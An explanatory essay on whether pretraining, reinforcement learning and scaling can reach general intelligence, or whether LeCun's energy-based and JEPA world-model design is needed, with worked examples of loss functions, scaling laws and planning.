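# Can current AI methods reach general intelligence, or are new ones such as energy-based models needed?

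## What the dispute is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system whose abilities are as broad as a person's. The leading AI systems of 2026 are all built in roughly the same way. Engineers train a very large neural network to predict text and other data, then improve it with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and actions. Some researchers and companies expect this method, scaled up and refined, to reach general intelligence, while others expect it to fall short. The best-known doubter is Yann LeCun, a New York University professor and pioneer of modern neural networks, who founded the company AMI Labs to develop a different approach.

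Much of the dispute is about technical choices inside these systems, and much of the rest is about what people mean by "general intelligence" and "enough".

### How the current approach works

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. The biggest language models have more than a trillion of them. To train a network, a program repeatedly feeds it an example, measures how wrong the output is, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This procedure is called gradient descent.

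Suppose engineers want a network to do arithmetic. They begin with pretraining, the first and broadest stage, on trillions of tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). Somewhere in that text is the line "17 + 25 = 42". The network receives everything up to the equals sign and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. If it gives "42" a probability of 0.1, the error, which is the negative logarithm of that number, is about 2.3. Gradient descent then makes "42" likelier, and at a probability of 0.5 the error is down to 0.7. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a university textbook, write the whole objective as a single sum for the training to maximise:

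L = Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens the network can use, and Θ is the set of parameters. Nobody has to label the data by hand, because the correct next word is already in the text. The network is too small to memorise every possible sum, so reducing its error pushes it towards learning something like the rules of addition, along with grammar, facts and whatever else helps it predict the next word.

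Such a model is autoregressive, meaning it produces its output one token at a time, each conditioned on the tokens before it. During pretraining the model always receives the true preceding text, even after a bad guess, but when it generates text it has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes.

A freshly pretrained model continues text well but follows instructions poorly. Engineers therefore fine-tune it on examples of questions with good answers, and often on people's judgements of which answer is better. For arithmetic they can use a stronger signal, called a verifiable reward, because a computer can check the result. Suppose the model is asked how many pencils a school has left if it buys 17 boxes of 24 and loses 9 pencils. The model writes sixteen separate attempts, and a simple program gives each one a reward of 1 if its final number is 399 and 0 otherwise.

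If four of sixteen attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens of high-scoring attempts more likely and those of low-scoring attempts less likely. The program checks only the final answer, but attempts that first write out 17 × 24 = 408 and then subtract 9 tend to be right more often than attempts that give a number immediately, so the habit of writing out steps spreads. If all sixteen attempts fail, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from the problem.

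*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes this method in unusual detail. For the version called R1-Zero, the researchers started with a pretrained model and skipped the usual stage of training it to imitate human solutions. They rewarded only correct final answers and the required layout. During training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its written reasoning also grew longer, and it began to recheck its steps and try other approaches. Newer systems are far stronger, but their makers seldom publish the whole training procedure, so R1-Zero remains a useful example.

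A model's parameters stay fixed after training, but it can still do better by writing more before it answers, because each intermediate step becomes part of the text on which the next token depends. Developers now offer the amount of reasoning as a setting. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has five levels of reasoning, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a report from DeepLearning.AI.

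### What the leading systems add to text

Opus 5 takes in images as well as text. Other additions come from outside the network. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agent as a language model plus a harness, the ordinary code that assembles the model's input, runs the tools the model calls, passes back the results and repeats these steps until the task is done. With a harness, a model can do a long multiplication by writing a line of code for the computer to run and then reading the result.

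GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can work in the same applications as office staff, including those with no interface for programmers, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that its demonstrations included laying out a circuit board and drafting a tax return from a wage statement. Long jobs run into the model's context window, the limit on how much text it can take in at once. InfoQ (2026) reported that, for coding work, OpenAI added an experimental mechanism that lets Astra keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows for old requirements and test results.

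The term "language model" is now used loosely. Van Duijn and colleagues apply it to large networks that process computer code, images and tool commands. LeCun, a critic of the current approach, told the interviewer in Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, "We're never going to get to human-level AI by just training on text." A defender of that approach can fully agree, since the leading systems already train on more than text. The open question is whether images, tool results and similar data are a good enough substitute for experience of the physical world.

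### Where the two sides part

LeCun's alternatives are also neural networks. An energy-based model searches for the answer that a learned function scores as the best fit to the question. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is LeCun's design for predicting an abstract summary of missing data. Both are normally deep networks trained by gradient descent, and both can use the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

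LeCun does not object to large-scale learning from unlabelled data either. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), a position paper he co-wrote, credits self-supervised learning with the rise of GPT models and recommends it as the way forward. (In self-supervised learning, the training data supply their own answers, as in the sum above.) The paper also endorses the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that methods which improve with more computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject.

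The disagreement is narrower than the public argument suggests, and covers three questions. The first is whether the network should predict the next token or pixel, or an abstract representation that leaves out unpredictable detail. The second is how the system finds an answer. LeCun holds that reasoning is a kind of search, and in Gamble's interview he calls written reasoning a very inefficient way to push an autoregressive system towards it. The third is what data to use, with LeCun's side putting far more weight on video and other records of the physical world.

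These distinctions are not perfectly sharp. The DeepSeek team had R1-Zero answer each competition problem several times and combined the answers, which is already a crude form of search, and accuracy rose to 86.7%. LeCun's objection therefore has to be that such a search is too crude or takes too much computation, which measurements could test.

### Three meanings of general intelligence

People who agree about everything so far can still disagree about whether general intelligence is near, because they are measuring different things.

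One meaning of general intelligence is economic. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at Astra's launch that he personally believes the company has reached AGI, but left users to judge the model for themselves, Axios reported. Goldfeder and colleagues object that the definition is hard to test because an evaluator would need an ever-growing set of tasks. The answer also depends heavily on whether "work" includes plumbing, nursing and running a factory, or only what people do at a computer. OpenAI now relies on the term less. The principles that its chief executive, Sam Altman, rewrote in 2026 focus more on the present and on who holds power, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

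A second meaning of general intelligence is the ability to solve most problems that can be written down, such as proofs, programs, legal questions and exam papers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has used a definition close to this one, describing a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". This definition is the most favorable to current methods. LeCun grants that they work well in coding and mathematics, because he thinks reasoning in those fields consists of manipulating symbols. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google goes much further, arguing in Musser (2026), *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that AGI arrived with the first large language models, since predicting the next word requires wide knowledge of the world and makes an unlimited range of tasks possible. On this view, generality is separate from skill, so the early language models could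 be general without being very good, just as a pocket calculator can be superhuman but narrow.

The third meaning emphasizes learning. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given the knowledge it starts with. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, applies a similar standard when he tells Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet. By that measure, a model that can pass every exam may still be a poor learner if it had to read everything ever written first.

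Chollet's organisation, ARC Prize, tries to measure this kind of learning with ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. R&D World reported that Claude Opus 4.6 led an earlier ranking with 0.50%. GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's own reasoning between steps, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence against the idea that current systems can only repeat what they have practised. It does not settle the matter under the third meaning because, as ARC Prize points out, these environments are bounded and always respond to an action in the same way. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, once proposed a test without those limits, in which a machine has to go into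 a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Most people who care about quick learning want it to include physical tasks of that sort.

LeCun would drop the term AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that human intelligence is specialised, and that people miss this because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever but is weak by the standard of an ordinary modern chess program. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no single learning method is best for every problem. Hassabis replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He says brains are general in the sense that they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little of any of the three, so they can handle only a tiny fraction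 of possible problems.

Both points can be true. The theorem covers every conceivable problem, including those with no pattern, but a system used in the real world does not need to solve most of them.

The paper proposes replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system would qualify if it could adapt to outperform humans at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that they can't. It would be judged by how quickly it learns new skills, which is easier to measure than performance on a checklist of every task, though Goldfeder and colleagues don't specify who decides what is useful. This standard is higher than OpenAI's, so Brockman can say that AGI is here and LeCun can say that nothing like it is close, even if they agree on every test result. A language model would meet the new standard if it learned new tasks fast enough. Goldfeder and colleagues favour world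 models, which predict how a situation will change, but they say that the goal doesn't require any particular architecture.

### Four claims that people run together

Confusion also comes from treating four separate statements as one:

1. Current methods are useful.
2. Scaling alone is enough. Bigger networks, more data and more computing power will reach general intelligence with nothing else changed.
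3. Scaling plus ordinary improvements is enough.
4. A different architecture is needed.

Both sides agree that today's models are useful. LeCun says so plainly and accepts that they have a market, so their commercial success does not count against his argument.

The second claim is easy to attack, and it no longer describes what the leading developers do, which is to combine scaling with other improvements. R1-Zero gained 62 percentage points without any increase in the size of the network. OpenAI built Astra with its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 graphics processors, and for the first time gave other models a significant role in supervising the training. Showing that size by itself brings diminishing returns therefore refutes the second claim but not the third.

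The current dispute is between the third and fourth claims. Asked whether "these models" will lead to human-level intelligence, LeCun answered "Absolutely no". Someone who holds the third claim might say the same of the models on sale today, but expect their successors to get there after a few more years of changes. An intermediate position is that a different architecture is not strictly necessary, but might reach human-level intelligence sooner or with far less data and electricity. Even if the fourth claim is right, the architecture needed may not be JEPA or an energy-based model.

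### What would count as a new paradigm

The answer then depends on where "ordinary improvements" end and a new paradigm begins. Researchers use the word "paradigm" freely. Van Duijn and colleagues call agentic language models "another paradigm shift", on the grounds that more of the learning now happens while the model is in use. If every such step is a new paradigm, LeCun has already been right several times. But he could never be right under a definition that counts anything a language-model company releases as an ordinary improvement.

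A stricter test is whether engineers can keep the pretrained network. A change is an improvement if they can train that network further or build something around it. It is a new paradigm if they have to start again, with a network trained to predict something else or a different procedure for finding answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is an improvement, since DeepSeek applied it to a finished base model. So are tools, harnesses and notes that carry over between context windows. A JEPA trained from scratch on video, with a planner that searches through its predictions, would be a new paradigm.

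Some cases are hard to classify. A generative world model, which produces the next frames of a video, is a new network, but it keeps the old objective of predicting the data themselves. Continual learning, meaning lasting learning from new experience after training, would be an improvement if it came from further adjusting the same network and a new paradigm if it required a different kind of network. Hybrids are the hardest, and LeCun expects one. He told Gamble that language "will serve as an interface to a system that thinks". A pretrained language model could remain in such a system as the part that handles language. A sensible way to classify a hybrid would be to replace each part in turn with something simpler and see which replacement destroys the ability to solve new problems.

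## The case that current methods are enough

People at the leading laboratories usually expect scaling plus ordinary improvements to be enough, but they disagree about how large those improvements have to be.

### What the laboratories say

Greg Brockman of OpenAI is among the most confident that current methods are enough. In April 2026 he said in Kantrowitz's interview, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that OpenAI had settled how far text models can go: "it is going to go to AGI". The company had just dropped its video generator to focus on the GPT models, which also handle speech and make pictures.

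At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September, Brockman ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", Axios reported. His other remarks were more careful. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that its era had begun, according to the blog Spyglass. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out that this is a claim about history, and that OpenAI did not say it had measured AGI and found that Astra passed. A month earlier, OpenAI's chief futurist had similarly suggested in Achiam and Jaffee's *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* (2026) that society may already have crossed the threshold without fully recognising it.

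Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers to talk about "a country of geniuses in a data center". In a February 2026 interview, Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he was clear that it did not exist yet, but gave 90% odds that it would arrive within ten years and had a hunch that it would take one to three. He still holds a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute", which says that clever techniques matter little compared with a few basic ingredients: computing power, plenty of broad and good data, long training, an objective that keeps working at any scale, and numerical stability. He thought that existing methods "may just be enough", but allowed that there might be gaps.

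Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*), expects more to be missing. In January 2026 he put the chance of AGI within the decade at 50%, though not from models built exactly like today's (Fortune, 2026). In another interview that week (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*), he leaned towards thinking that one or two more big breakthroughs were needed, in areas such as continual learning, memory and long-term planning. But he was sure that large pretrained models would be part of the answer, and questioned only whether they are "a key component or the only component". He rejected LeCun's view that they are a dead end.

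Hassabis then thought AGI was five to ten years away. By October he was saying two to three, according to the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (*从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现*, 2026). He could still think AGI needs breakthroughs if he expects them soon.

These forecasts rest on an argument with five steps. To predict varied data well, a network must model whatever produced the data. Prediction improves reliably with scale. Reinforcement learning turns the resulting knowledge into skill. Researchers have repeatedly overcome obstacles that looked fundamental. And engineers can supply whatever is still missing as tools, memory or new training data.

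### Learning the world by predicting it

Brockman says that a trained network comes to understand "the underlying rules that generated the data" and can apply them in new contexts. Amodei gives an example from the early GPT models. Someone types in a list of house sizes and prices, and the model continues it by doing a rough linear regression, although it has never seen that list.

Models need varied training data to generalise. According to Amodei, GPT-1 learned from about a billion words of mostly literary text, and getting better at fan fiction did not make it much better at anything else. Generalisation appeared with GPT-2, which was trained on pages from across the internet. A network can predict one kind of text with a few narrow tricks, but no such trick works across texts as different as contracts, chess games and chemistry homework.

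*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sets out a theoretical argument based on AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every explanation of its observations that a computer program could express, and gives more weight to shorter programs. An explanation that takes ten more bits to write down starts with about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI then plans its actions using the whole weighted mixture. No computer can run AIXI, but pretraining a huge network to predict the internet roughly approximates the way it makes predictions, and the approximation should improve with scale. The DeepMind team think this gives some support to pushing current methods a long way, but call the argument "neither complete nor conclusive".

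One weakness is that people produced most of the data. A model that captures the human concepts behind this writing may not be able to form its own. Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the report, calls this the abstraction barrier. It seems highly improbable to the team that a modern model trained on as many tokens as usual, but only on knowledge from before Newton, would reason its way to general relativity. Hassabis has proposed an easier version of this test, with a cutoff of 1910.

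The pre-Newton case is a thought experiment, so it illustrates the worry but does not confirm it. Models have since proved previously unproved theorems, though a proof may not need a new concept. The DeepMind team itself replies that huge numbers of fast copies of a model could still achieve a great deal together, and that learning by interacting with the world might remove the barrier.

Another weakness is that a model trained only to predict may treat its own actions as evidence about the world. Suppose a medical record shows that a doctor prescribed an antibiotic. The prescription is evidence that the doctor saw signs of infection, so a good predictor raises its estimate that the patient has one. If the model writes the prescription itself, it has learned nothing new about the patient, yet it may still raise its estimate. Genewein and colleagues list such "self-delusions" among the problems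 that might require major changes. The natural remedy is reinforcement learning, which trains the model on the results of its own actions.

### What the scaling laws predict

Defenders of scaling have an unusual advantage, which is a formula. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 networks of different sizes and fitted this equation to the results:

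L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, the average prediction error per token. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. A/Nᵃ is the extra error from using a finite network, and B/Dᵇ is the extra error from using finite data. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

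Here is what they give for two DeepMind models of the time, Gopher and Chinchilla, and for an imaginary model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and data:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | A/Nᵃ | B/Dᵇ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Ten times Chinchilla | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

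Chinchilla used about as much computing power to train as Gopher but performed better with a quarter of the parameters, because Gopher had been trained on too little data. Developers changed their plans accordingly. The hypothetical model would need about a hundred times as much computing power as Chinchilla, and would roughly halve the part of the loss that training can remove, from about 0.25 to 0.12.

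These numbers are specific to the text and network designs of 2022, and when Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2024, they put the floor at about 1.82 instead of 1.69. The shape of the curve matters more. Returns diminish steeply, so scaling works only if computing power grows exponentially, and so far it has. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware performance for the same money grows 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms make each unit of computation three times as effective. Multiplied together and rounded down, these gains increase "effective compute" about tenfold a year, or a hundredfold in two years.

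However, it is hard to tell from a model's loss what the model can do. When loss falls from 1.94 to 1.81, the typical probability the model gives to the correct token rises from about 14% to 16%, but that doesn't show whether it can now run a laboratory. Ability can also seem to jump while loss falls smoothly. If an answer has ten tokens and all of them must be right, raising the accuracy on each from 80% to 95% raises the success rate from 11% to 60%. Genewein and colleagues identify the link between scale and capability as the main uncertainty about scaling. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by extrapolating test scores directly, though only for abilities that someone has a test for. A recent method puts different models and benchmarks on a common scale for this purpose.

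Data may run out too. With Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.85 even for an infinitely large network, so adding parameters cannot make up for missing text. The DeepMind team cites an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade, and models that train naively on their own output can get worse. The standard reply is to have a model use extra computation to find better answers than it would normally give, then train the next model on those. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, reached superhuman strength at chess and Go this way. The rules of those games determine who won, but for essays or business plans the method depends on how well a judge can pick the better answers.

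Money is a harder limit for any single company. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from roughly $100 million in 2023 to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. Data centres take a year or two to build, so the company has to order them before it knows what it will earn. If it committed to a trillion dollars a year of computing and then took in only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. So even someone who strongly believes in scaling can't spend as if it were certain. On the DeepMind figures, though, better hardware and algorithms would still multiply effective compute by about 4.5 a year if the industry's spending stopped growing, and a hundredfold increase would take three years instead of two.

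### Turning knowledge into skill

Amodei sees the same regularity in reinforcement learning. He says that each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points to scores on mathematics contests, and that Anthropic finds this pattern across a wide variety of tasks. Outsiders can check little of this. Patel pointed out that reinforcement learning had no public scaling law, unlike pretraining.

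Patel also asked Amodei why companies build separate practice environments to teach models office tasks, such as using a particular messaging program or spreadsheet. People don't need that, and Patel suggested, paraphrasing Richard Sutton, that the environments make up for the lack of a real learning algorithm. Amodei answered that their purpose is variety. He compared reinforcement learning on contest mathematics to GPT-1's training on fan fiction, as a narrow early stage, and said that once the practice is broad enough, skill should carry over to tasks outside it. He conceded that models need far more data than people do, and called this a puzzle that probably doesn't matter. He argued that a human brain starts with structure from evolution, while a network starts with random numbers, so pretraining has to supply some of what people get from evolution as well as some of what they learn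 in childhood.

If Amodei is right, models should need less special training for each new office program than for the last. If spending on practice environments instead keeps growing with the number of tasks, Sutton's complaint looks stronger.

Amodei's remaining doubt is about work that no program can score, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. He says Anthropic already sees substantial generalisation from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones, and he expects any failure to be partial. Genewein and colleagues are less confident. They describe an "evaluation problem": training towards general intelligence needs plentiful, rapid feedback that stays reliable after the model becomes better than its human judges. AI systems can help people judge faster, but the team considers breadth and safety unsolved. Evaluation seems the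 weakest point in the argument because the other steps increasingly depend on it. Even the plan for avoiding a shortage of text needs a way to tell good answers from bad.

### The record so far

Recent progress gives some support to the view that current methods are enough. Amodei recalls that models' scores on OSWorld, a test of using ordinary computer programs, rose from roughly 15% to between 65% and 70% in about fifteen months. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even more during 2026. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that talk of a slowdown a year earlier had puzzled people inside DeepMind, because they had seen great improvements throughout. Genewein and colleagues list several faults that might have been fundamental, including invented facts and vulnerability to malicious instructions hidden in a document, and report that all of them have lessened to some degree in newer models.

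AI's record of overcoming past obstacles is limited evidence that current methods are enough. The record is a biased sample, because developers work on obstacles that benchmarks measure, and people notice when those are overcome. Some obstacles also required new ideas, such as training models to reason in writing, and not just greater scale.

AI can also overcome an obstacle without the expected result. In 2023 Amodei predicted to Patel that within three years, a model would be hard to tell from a generally well-educated human in an hour's conversation. Patel agreed that this had come true. But he had assumed that any such system could do large parts of white-collar work, and it could not.

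Progress may also require more and more researchers. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at the historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They answer that if AI systems can do research, a company can get that increase by running more copies of them.

### Adding what is missing

Brockman told Kantrowitz, "It's no longer just about the model. It's about the harness," meaning the software around the model. Training data can also fill gaps. Brockman says OpenAI's models used to win programming competitions but struggle with real companies' untidy code. He says the company then built training environments that imitated these conditions, including odd interruptions, and caught up with its competitors.

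Learning on the job is a much harder test. Patel's video editors spend months learning his tastes and his audience's. When he gives models similar work, such as choosing the best clips from a transcript, they do "a seven-out-of-ten job", and he can't help them improve as he would an employee. Amodei replied that programmers seldom make this complaint, because a model can read an entire codebase into its context and pick up in minutes what takes a new employee six months. Patel countered that code is a special case, because a codebase already contains in writing what a newcomer needs to know, and most jobs have no such record.

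Amodei would lengthen the context window until it could hold such a record. A million tokens would already take a person days or weeks to read, and he considers going further an engineering problem. When Patel said that models seem to get worse with very long inputs, Amodei suggested that developers may be training them on shorter inputs than the models later handle in use. Hassabis wants a method that "actually changes the model over time" rather than just putting data in its context window, and in January he said that nobody had worked out how to do this.

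This part of the argument risks being impossible to disprove, because its supporters can always say that whatever is missing will be added next. Predictions with dates make it easier to test. Amodei saw a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two, so if models still can't learn on the job in early 2028, that should count against him. Brockman also hedges. When asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on one line of models, he said "absolutely, yes", and the company has continued its video research for use in robots.

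### DeepMind's routes beyond AGI

*From AGI to ASI* is mostly about what happens after AGI, which it defines as roughly the ability of a median person on most cognitive tasks. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem. The report describes four routes from AGI to ASI: scaling, paradigm shifts, large groups of cooperating agents, and AI that improves AI. Genewein (2026) keeps the same four in a November essay, *What comes after AGI?* The routes can all run at once, and progress on one may speed up the others.

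Scaling is the only route to general intelligence with a past trend to extrapolate. The DeepMind team don't think raw computation is enough by itself, since brute-force search fails even at chess, and programs became strong by learning where to look. But once a human-level system exists, its owners could run millions of copies at many times human speed, and the team find it hard to argue that this would fall short of superintelligence. They think the central question may be whether the supply of money, chips and energy can keep growing for long enough. This argument supports current methods only if those methods can reach AGI first.

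The report is more reserved than Brockman on that point. It describes a "relatively broad consensus" that the standard recipe of pretraining, fine-tuning, reasoning and tools is not enough for human-level AGI. The missing pieces include continual learning, near-unlimited context and sound decisions in changing situations. The report counts these as "evolutions" of the current paradigm because large groups of researchers are already working on them with the biggest models. A paradigm shift would be something like a completely new architecture or training procedure, and would probably come only after the evolutions had stalled.

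The report counts a wide range of changes as evolutions of the current paradigm, including Mamba, a type of network that handles long inputs with less computation than a transformer and that engineers normally train from scratch. It classes a reliable internal world model as an evolution too, but an explicit one as a possible paradigm shift. A laboratory could therefore adopt much of what LeCun recommends and still call the result an evolution.

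## LeCun's case for a different architecture

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, published five months before ChatGPT came out, LeCun (2022) proposed a complete design for a machine that could learn, reason and plan. He says almost all of its ideas came from other people, and that his contribution was to fit them together.

In the paper, LeCun starts by asking why a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving systems need enormous amounts of practice and are still less reliable. He argues that the teenager already has a world model, which predicts that taking a bend too fast will end badly, so the teenager doesn't need to try it. A system that learns only by trial and error may have to skid thousands of times to learn the same thing.

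### The six modules

Imagine that a robot built to LeCun's design has to get from a flat in New York to Paris. Each of its six modules has a job:

| Module | What it does | On the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Turns sensor data into a representation of the current situation | Registers the door and the suitcase but drops the pattern of the wallpaper |
| World model | Predicts the next state from the current state and a possible action | Predicts how long a taxi will take to reach the airport |
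| Cost | Gives each real or predicted state one number, the energy, which is higher for worse states | Gives a high number to missing the flight |
| Actor | Proposes sequences of actions and looks for the one with the lowest total cost | Compares the taxi with the train |
| Short-term memory | Stores states with their times and costs | Keeps track of where the passport is |
| Configurator | Sets up the other modules for the task | Makes being in Paris the current goal |

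The cost module drives everything the robot does. It adds up two kinds of terms:

C(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

The IC terms are intrinsic costs, which penalise events such as a collision or a flat battery. Engineers fix these costs in advance and training can't change them, so LeCun would also put safety rules among them. The TC terms come from the critic, a trainable network that predicts future intrinsic costs. Standing at check-in without a passport does the robot no immediate harm, but the critic can learn from stored memories that such states lead to intrinsic costs later. The configurator adjusts the weights u and v to emphasise different goals at different times.

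### Slow planning and fast reactions

In the design's slow mode, which LeCun calls Mode-2, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the resulting states one after another, and the cost module adds up their energies. The actor keeps revising the sequence until the total energy is low. The robot carries out only the first action or first few, observes what happened, and makes a new plan. Control engineers have long used this method, known as model-predictive control. LeCun's version differs in that the robot learns its world model and part of its cost function.

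Suppose check-in closes in 80 minutes. The train to the airport takes 70 minutes, while a taxi takes 45 in light traffic and 95 in heavy traffic. The cost is one point per minute of travel, plus 500 for missing the flight. If the world model predicts only light traffic, the taxi costs 45 points and the train 70, so the robot takes the taxi. But the robot can't see the traffic from the flat, so LeCun gives the world model an extra input, called a latent variable, which stands for whatever the robot doesn't know. Here it has two values, light and heavy. If the chance of heavy traffic is 10%, the taxi's average cost is 0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × 595 = 100, which is more than the train's 70, so the robot should take the train.

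All the modules are differentiable, meaning that a computer can calculate how a tiny change in one of their inputs would affect the final cost. The actor can therefore plan by gradient descent. Training uses gradient descent to change a network's parameters, but here the parameters stay fixed and the actions change, for instance by moving the departure a few minutes earlier for as long as that lowers the predicted cost. There is nothing halfway between a taxi and a train, so the actor needs another method to choose between them, such as searching a tree of options. LeCun warns that planning by gradient descent may be very difficult in practice even where it is possible.

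Planning every movement would be slow. The robot also has only one world model, so it can plan only one complex task at a time. In the fast mode, Mode-1, a policy network computes an action directly from the current state, which is good enough for walking round a chair. LeCun compares the two modes to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast "System 1" and slow "System 2".

A skill can also move from the slow mode to the fast one. The robot first plans a task, then trains the policy network to choose the same actions without planning. AlphaZero learned chess and Go in a similar way, and language models also learn this way when developers train them on answers that took extra computation to find. The two sides largely agree on this point.

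### Planning at several levels

A robot that issues a hundred motor commands a second would need more than four million for a twelve-hour trip. Even if only two things could happen at each step, 20 steps would give over a million possible futures. The robot also doesn't know enough to plan in that much detail, since how it should move its legs at the airport in Paris depends on who is standing in the way.

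LeCun's solution is a stack of world models. The lowest predicts detailed states a moment ahead, and each higher one predicts coarser states further ahead. At the top, the trip might have three steps: reach the airport, fly, and reach the hotel. The top level's "actions" are conditions for the level below to meet, such as being at the airport before check-in closes. A cost function measures how far the lower level's predicted state is from meeting the condition, and the lower level chooses a plan that reduces this gap. It then sets conditions for the next level down, such as getting out of the flat, and so on down to the motor commands.

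Planning through learned subgoals is the most attractive part of the design and also the least finished. In most earlier systems, programmers had to define the intermediate steps by hand, and LeCun wanted the machine to learn them. But he left open how the configurator, which he called the "most mysterious" part of the proposal, would learn to divide a task into subgoals. He also wasn't sure that anyone could train the stacked version from video.

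*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the robot also has no good place to keep lasting facts, such as the entry rules for France. If the facts are in the world model's parameters, updating them requires retraining, and if they are in the short-term memory, they are lost when it is cleared. The paper also criticizes the memory for having no index by time, which seems unfair, because LeCun's version stores a time with each state. The objection about facts is sound, though engineers could presumably give the robot a search engine, as they do with language models.

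### Why not predict every pixel

LeCun's central argument is that most details of the physical future are unpredictable. In Gamble, he gives the example of a pen balanced on someone's hand, which will certainly fall when the person lets go, though nobody can predict which way.

Suppose a network has to predict the next frames of a video of the pen, and training penalises the squared error in each pixel. To keep things simple, let the pen fall left or right with equal probability. A pixel on the left, where the pen might land, then has the value 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. If the network predicts p, its average error is

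½(1 − p)² + ½p²

This is 0.5 if the network predicts 0 or 1, but 0.25 if it predicts ½. The network's best prediction is therefore an image of two half-transparent pens, which never occurs in reality. LeCun notes that early video predictors produced blurry frames.

A JEPA predicts a representation of the future instead. The representation can encode that the pen has fallen, which is true whichever way it falls. If the direction matters, a latent variable can represent it, with one clear prediction for each value. The representation can leave out details such as the carpet's texture, but training must stop the network from leaving out everything, because an empty representation is the easiest to predict.

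Blur alone doesn't rule out generative models. LeCun's paper mentions several kinds that reduce it by using latent variables, which lets them show one possible future instead of an average. He objects that these models still have to account for every leaf and ripple, and can't drop irrelevant details.

He also thinks text is a special case. A language model can express its uncertainty as a list of probabilities, one for each token in its vocabulary, but no list could cover every possible image. Even a 100-by-100 grid of pixels, each black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with about 3,000 digits. However, there are also far too many possible pages of text to list, and language models get around this by predicting one token at a time. A network can also generate an image piece by piece, so the argument shows at most that generating images of the physical future is wasteful,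 and experiments can measure how wasteful it is.

LeCun also draws on experience. He told Gamble that he had worked on learning from video for over 15 years and had essentially failed for the first ten because he was trying to predict pixels. This is some evidence against that approach, although the networks of those years were much smaller than today's.

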